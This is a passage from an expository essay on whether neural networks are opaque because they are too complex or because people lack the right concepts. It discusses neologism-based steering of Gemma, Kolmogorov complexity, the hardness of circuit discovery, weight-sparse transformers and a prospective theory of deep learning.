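Here *g* is how much training has raised the log-probability of the wanted answer, and *b* is the same for the unwanted one. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The first term rewards widening the gap between the two answers. Alone, it would allow both to become less likely, as long as the unwanted one fell further. The second term discourages that. In a model with seven billion weights, the word may consist of only 4,096 numbers, and the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

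Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tried this on Google's Gemma. When asked repeatedly to guess a whole number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always answered 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a number picked at random. Its guesses became much more varied when the request included a new word for variety. The researchers trained another word to carry a concept in the opposite direction, from the model to people, using answers that Gemma itself had rated highly or poorly. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma gave an effusive one, but when asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused and warned of hazardous ingredients. Answers to the two kinds of request averaged 3.8 and 3.2 on Gemma's own five-point scale.

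*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger set of experiments, with new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. On average, the words moved Gemma 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples. The weakest, for long answers, moved it only 36% of the way.

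All seven concepts already have English names, so we can learn little from these results about concepts that people lack. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, compared new words with plain English instructions on another model, Mistral 7B. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and the instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the instruction did better, by 85.7% to 69.2%. *Concept Tokens* (2026) describes training a word from written definitions instead of sample answers, which also requires people to have the concept already.

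The best evidence for the argument comes from a concept with no everyday name. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a word for answers to which a stronger model, Gemini, would assign a higher probability than to Gemma's usual ones. When a request contained this word, 67% of Gemma's answers met that description, compared with 28% when the request contained five examples instead. People could use the word to ask for such answers, but it did not show them what made an answer probable.

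### Using a word without understanding it

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept this distinction. They write that we can refer to a concept without understanding it, and they count a new word as a success if it lets people and models communicate something useful. That is a reasonable test of a tool, which people can use without understanding how it works.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked the model what its new words meant. They checked an answer by putting it into the request in place of the new word and measuring whether the model behaved the same way. Descriptions compiled from the model's answers to a questionnaire closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with only 25% for the single words it first offered as synonyms.

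A description can pass this test without helping a person. Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and also shortened a Gemini model's answers. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms", because no English speaker would take "lack" to mean "brief".

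The description of the word for wrong answers has a different fault. It tells a model to reply with random words or strings of characters, or to refuse to engage. These instructions produced even worse answers than the new word did, closing 127% of the gap. Random characters are wrong answers, but the description would give a person a poor idea of ordinary mistakes. The check measures how well a description steers a model, so an inaccurate description can still score well.

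A better test would have people apply the concept themselves. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes having them predict whether a machine's concept is present in a new chess position. Schut and colleagues' players did not take such a test, since nobody told them which puzzles illustrated the same concept. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) already train models to name, recognise and compare examples of a new word's meaning. People who claimed to understand the word could attempt the same exercises.

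### How many words would be enough?

Even if people can learn individual machine concepts, they may not be able to learn enough of them. The replacement model that Lindsey and colleagues built for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, far more than anyone could learn as vocabulary. A language that covered the whole model might be as hard to take in as the model itself.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect only useful words to survive, and they rely on combining a limited stock of words to express an unlimited range of meanings. The evidence on combining words is mixed so far. When Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained three words together and used all three in one request, the model scored 0.48 for satisfying them jointly, compared with 0.39 when it had examples instead. But when Park and colleagues put both of their words into one request, the word for child-friendly answers closed only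 23.4% of the gap, down from 69.2%.

A vocabulary can be useful even if nobody has an overview of all of it, as Wittgenstein observed of ordinary language. It is harder to say which concepts would get words. If words survive because people often need them, a model's rare behaviours will be the last to get names, and Hendrycks and Hiscott worry most about those behaviours. People do have words for rare disasters, such as "meltdown", but somebody had to think of the disaster before it could be named.

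## Why the two diagnoses are hard to separate in learned systems

A network that nobody can explain may be too complex, or it may only seem so because we lack the right concepts. A new concept can shorten the description of a machine without changing the machine. Once we can explain the network, we can tell which diagnosis was right by looking at what made the explanation possible. Most of what happens inside large networks is still unexplained, and there are reasons to think the two diagnoses are hard to separate in any learned system.

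### A million digits of π

Copying out a file of a million digits that begins 3141592653 takes a million characters, but someone who recognises the number can write "the first million digits of π", which takes 29. Recognising the number shortens the description by a factor of more than 30,000 without changing the file.

In 1965 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proposed a measure that seems to remove most of this dependence on vocabulary. The Kolmogorov complexity of a file, K, is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it and then stops. The figure still varies with the programming language, since a language with π built in needs a shorter program. But a result known as the invariance theorem limits the variation. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every file x,

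K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

The proof of this uses an interpreter for B written in language A. Putting the interpreter in front of any program written in B gives a program in A, and c is the interpreter's length. A language without a built-in π needs only a few hundred extra characters to compute it, so the file is simple in every ordinary language. Most files of a million digits are complex in every ordinary language, because there are far too few short programs to print them all.

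The invariance theorem supports the complexity diagnosis less than it seems to. Under the theorem, changing the description language changes a file's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest description, by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the file. That constant hardly matters for a million digits, but it can easily be longer than the one-paragraph explanation that a person can keep in mind. The theorem also applies only to the shortest possible descriptions, which people may not have found. A short program can generate the digits of π, but the digits pass the usual statistical tests for randomness, so an analyst who had never heard of π could run all the tests and report in good faith that the file had no pattern. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every file, so no general method can check such a report.

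A short description may not be easy to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat understanding as a kind of compression, but point out that a zip file is not obviously easier to understand than the original. They also stress that how accurate an explanation must be, and how to measure that accuracy, depend on its purpose. A description that reproduced every activation exactly would include a lot of noise.

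Researchers who call a network too complex can know only that its description is long in the terms they have tried, at the accuracy they want. Its complexity is still not a matter of opinion, just as the digits of π do not become random because an analyst doesn't know the rule that generates them.

### No designer to ask

Unlike a compiled program, a trained network has no source code to recover. This matters most when an explanation is incomplete. An engineer who finds an unexplained group of transistors on a chip can ask the designers what it is for. In a trained network, the unexplained part may be an accident of training, which no new concept would make shorter to describe, or it may come from a mechanism that nobody has thought of.

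In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) compare training to the natural systems that scientists call complex. They study the opacity of the learning process, meaning our failure to understand how the weights change over time, and address the finished network only indirectly. They trace this opacity to features that training shares with complex systems rather than to a lack of access, since researchers can record every step of training.

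One is sensitivity to starting conditions. A standard illustration is to apply this rule over and over:

new x = 4x(1 − x)

Applying the rule x → 4x(1 − x) ten times takes 0.51 to about 0.530 and 0.52 to about 0.996. In neural networks, the method of drawing random starting weights can also greatly affect the result. In one study, two methods that differed only in the spread of the weights produced test errors up to 12% apart. In another, training succeeded with one method and failed with the other.

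Training also involves feedback, because the slope that determines how a weight changes depends on the other weights, and each change alters the slopes for the rest. Researchers usually can't solve such a process on paper, so they run it and generalise from experiments. Finally, training is sensitive to the data. In one experiment, an imperceptible change to a single training image reversed the network's answers on 16 of 30 test images.

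Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because removing these features would fundamentally change how networks learn. But an unpredictable process can have a result that is easy to describe. A ball placed on the ridge of a roof may roll down either side, but it is easy to see where it ends up. Sensitive training therefore need not make the trained network hard to explain, though it does mean that researchers can't work out the network's organisation from its training recipe as they might work out a chip's from its specification.

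### Trained on people's words

Language models also learn from human language, which, according to Sluga, is used in too many different ways for anyone to survey. One might infer that the models inherit this variety, but Sluga was not writing about them.

People use the word "deceive" for forged invoices, poker bluffs, surprise parties and moths that look like bark. A model that predicts text about these cases well has to treat them differently in many respects. Suppose researchers train a probe for deception on forged invoices and it then misses surprise parties. The complexity diagnosis is that the model handles deception in more ways than the probe could capture. On the conceptual diagnosis, "deception" was the wrong thing to look for, because nothing in the model corresponds to the word as a whole. These are nearly the same claim, since the model handles deception in many ways because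 people use the word in many ways.

Sluga's idea of hyper-complexity, in which people's views of a system are part of the system, also seems to apply. The training text contains dictionaries, grammars and instructions for arithmetic as well as ordinary uses of words and numbers, which is how Claude could describe carrying the 1 while it added by another method. Later models also learn from what people write about earlier ones. This feedback is less direct than in politics, since a new explanation cannot change a model whose weights are already fixed, but it may affect how the next model describes itself.

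This argument covers only part of what language models do. Counting the characters in a line, for example, has little to do with the variety of human usage, and researchers have explained much of how models do it. Varied usage also doesn't imply that a model produces it by equally varied means. A short program can print the digits of π, which look patternless, and a fairly compact mechanism might produce usage that looks just as disorderly.

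### Keeping the terms fixed

All of this makes diagnosis harder, but it does not show that the two diagnoses are the same. An object's speed depends on the reference point, but we can still compare two speeds once we have chosen one. Similarly, researchers can keep their terms fixed while adding people and computers, or keep the data fixed while changing the terms. Gurnee and colleagues changed the terms by replacing dictionary entries with curves, and their account of line lengths became shorter.

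Once the terms of a question are fixed, we can sometimes prove how hard it is to answer. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, did this for the search for circuits. They defined a circuit as any subset of a multilayer perceptron's units, together with the connections between them. They asked whether a network has a circuit of at most *u* units that gives the same output as the whole network on a particular input. They also considered a version in which the circuit must match the network on every possible input.

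A network with 100 units has about 10³⁰ subsets of units, too many to try them all. Adolfi and colleagues proved that both versions are NP-hard, so no method can answer every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size, unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

One proof by Adolfi and colleagues turns an older hard problem into a question about circuits. The older problem is to decide, from a list of people and who knows whom, whether there is a group of *k* people who all know one another. Adolfi and colleagues build a network with one unit for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. They choose the weights so that the network has a sufficient circuit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 units exactly when such a group exists. For a group of four, the circuit has six units for the pairs, four for the people and the two extra units, or 12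 in all. A fast method for finding the smallest circuits would therefore also find these groups quickly. They also proved that no fast method can guarantee finding a circuit within some fixed number of units of the smallest.

These results concern the worst case. The networks in the proof encode puzzles about acquaintances, and training may never produce anything like them. Many NP-hard problems are easy in most cases that arise in practice. The results also describe how the work grows with network size, so they do not rule out an exhaustive search of a small network, such as the one Méloux and colleagues carried out on XOR.

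In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) defend their focus on the worst case by arguing, reasonably, that nobody knows enough about the circuits in real networks to assume anything more favourable. They also suggest that the failures of existing methods show that real problems are at least as hard as the theory implies. This is less convincing, because a method can also fail if sets of units are the wrong thing to look for.

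The proofs weaken Potts's argument that neural networks should be easier to understand than organisms because researchers can inspect and alter every part. Some questions about a network are hard to answer even with complete access. Adolfi and colleagues conclude that fast methods will need more knowledge of how networks are structured, or restrictions on their architecture. A good concept provides such knowledge, as the concept of a register did for the program that finds registers in chips, so their remedy for complexity is close to a conceptual one.

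### Four meanings of "minimal"

The difficulty of finding a circuit also depends on what researchers count as one. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and uses XOR to combine six parts:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0

Identical parts cancel in pairs, so the output is always x₂. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four possible meanings of a "minimal" circuit for this behaviour.

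| Condition | Example | Number of parts |
|---|---|---|
| Removing at least one of the parts breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ | 5 |
| Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ | 3 |
| Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ | 2 |
| No working circuit has fewer parts | v₁ | 1 |

The last two circuits have no part in common, yet each reproduces the network perfectly and contains nothing superfluous. (The five-part circuit also meets the second condition, so even a single definition can allow circuits of different sizes.)

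A circuit that meets the weakest definition takes much less computation to find. Researchers can put the parts in some order and remove them one after another. The whole network works and an empty one doesn't, so at some point removing a part must break the circuit. They can find such a point by repeatedly halving the range it must lie in, which takes about 20 tests for a network with a million parts. The resulting circuit has one part that is certainly essential, but may have many that are useless.

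How hard it is to find a circuit therefore depends partly on how "circuit" is defined, but the easier questions have less informative answers. The 2025 study covers many kinds of circuit, such as the set of units that every working circuit must contain, and finds that many of these searches are hard too. All of its definitions are also based on the network's individual units. If features lie along directions spread over many units, even the smallest set of units may be a poor explanation.

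### Explanatory optimism

The proofs about circuits are compatible with people being able to understand an explanation once they have it, even if it may take years to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "principle of explanatory optimism" for the belief that people could understand such explanations. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence of the relevant kind, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak form claims this only for most of the important behaviour. The principle would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which nobody could ever translate into human terms.

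Ayonrinde and Jaburi present this principle as a conjecture and leave the arguments for its truth to others. They claim that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless at least the weak form holds. They offer an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other given enough time and memory, and perhaps minds that can explain things are general-purpose in a similar way. Another part of their paper gives the principle some indirect support. Networks handle new cases only because the world has regularities, and a system that follows regularities has a shorter description than a full list of what it does.

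The analogy is weak because imitating something is different from understanding it. With a pencil and unlimited time, a person could work through all the arithmetic in a language model without learning why it gave its answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also need to define which minds can explain which others, but they leave that for future work. The argument from regularities is better, but it applies only to what a network has generalised, and they concede that networks also memorise answers and use faulty heuristics. Much also depends on what counts as "important", since Hendrycks and Hiscott expect the dangers to lie in behaviour so rare that an account of most of what a model does could leave it out.

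The field also probably doesn't need the principle. Gurnee and colleagues explained much of how a model breaks lines of text, and their explanation would still hold if most of the model turned out to be beyond human understanding. Even the strong form of the principle is compatible with the complexity diagnosis. It rules out concepts that people could never grasp, but not explanations that would take a thousand years to study, which are out of reach in practice.

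### Training networks to be simpler

Engineers can also change the network to suit the terms they already have. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had only a few connections.

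Researchers tested sparse and ordinary dense models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each choice, they looked for the smallest circuit that performed well when the rest of the model was frozen at its average activation. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

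The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit is positive on both single and double opening marks. Another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text.

A different circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, which it needs when the list is inside another list. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. This account predicts mistakes on very long nested lists, where the same brackets make up a smaller share of the text and the average falls. The model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

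The smaller circuits show that the tasks did not require large ones. But Gao and colleagues counted individual units and channels in both kinds of model. If a dense model's features are spread over many units, counting this way makes its circuits look larger than they would in terms that matched those features. Some of the 16-fold difference may therefore come from the terms used to describe the circuits.

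The total description length of a model is a poor guide to how easy it is to understand. When Gao and colleagues enlarged a model without changing the number of non-zero weights, it became both more capable and easier to interpret. Its description also became longer, because it must include the position of each non-zero weight. This takes roughly 20 bits per weight if there are a million possible positions, and 30 if there are a billion.

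For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser made it worse at predicting code. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues find it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable ones. Sluga had a similar doubt about invented languages.

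Even sparse models are hard to understand as a whole. Gao and colleagues chose three tasks for their apparent simplicity and spent about a day explaining the circuit for each. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. That is progress, but explaining the parts may not be enough to understand the network, since Jonas and Kording could not understand the 6502 microprocessor from what each transistor did.

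To study ordinary models, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

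These results, which Gao and colleagues call preliminary, show that the dense model can respond to such a signal, but not that it normally uses the same circuit, because a successful edit is weak evidence of how an unedited model works. The shared failure on long lists is better evidence, since an explanation of one kind of model predicted a mistake in the other. Gao and colleagues still accept that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

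### A theory of training

Some researchers hope to explain much about networks without examining any one of them in detail. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect a theory of training like the physics of gases, which relates pressure to temperature without following each molecule. It would predict overall quantities, such as how a model's error falls as the model grows. They write that the central challenge is complexity rather than opacity, because researchers can already measure everything that happens in training.

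They have some successes to point to. Engineers have to choose the learning rate, the fraction of the slope by which each training step moves a weight. Under the usual conventions, the best learning rate falls as the layers get wider, so a value that suits a small network is wrong for a large one. Theorists instead wrote the learning rate in the form

learning rate = η₀ × (width)ᶜ

and worked out which powers to use for this and related settings. With the right powers, the best value of η₀ stays nearly the same at every width, so engineers can find it cheaply on a small network and use it on a large one.

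Stein and Raidl describe the choice of such settings as largely guesswork, and theorists removed some of that guesswork by changing the quantities they used. So better concepts can also remove some of the opacity that comes from training dynamics.

A theory of training might also help explain what the parts of a network are for, even though nobody designed them. Nobody designed the heart either, but biologists can say that it is for pumping blood and not for making a thumping noise, because they know how natural selection works. Simon and colleagues hope that knowing how training works will make sense of trained networks in the same way. They cite evidence that networks with different starting weights, architectures and even kinds of data often come to represent things similarly, and more so as they improve. What many networks share is then a good candidate for explanation, while differences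 between them are more likely to be accidental. But how much similarity researchers find depends on how they measure it, so they would first have to agree on a measure.

Simon and colleagues accept that their theory would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, and they list a formal definition of "feature" as an open problem. The theory might predict how often a model will be wrong without explaining why it refused a particular request. It would also have to include an account of the data, which for a language model means an account of human language. Simon and colleagues think looking for such an account may teach people something new about themselves, but if Sluga is right, the account is unlikely to be short.
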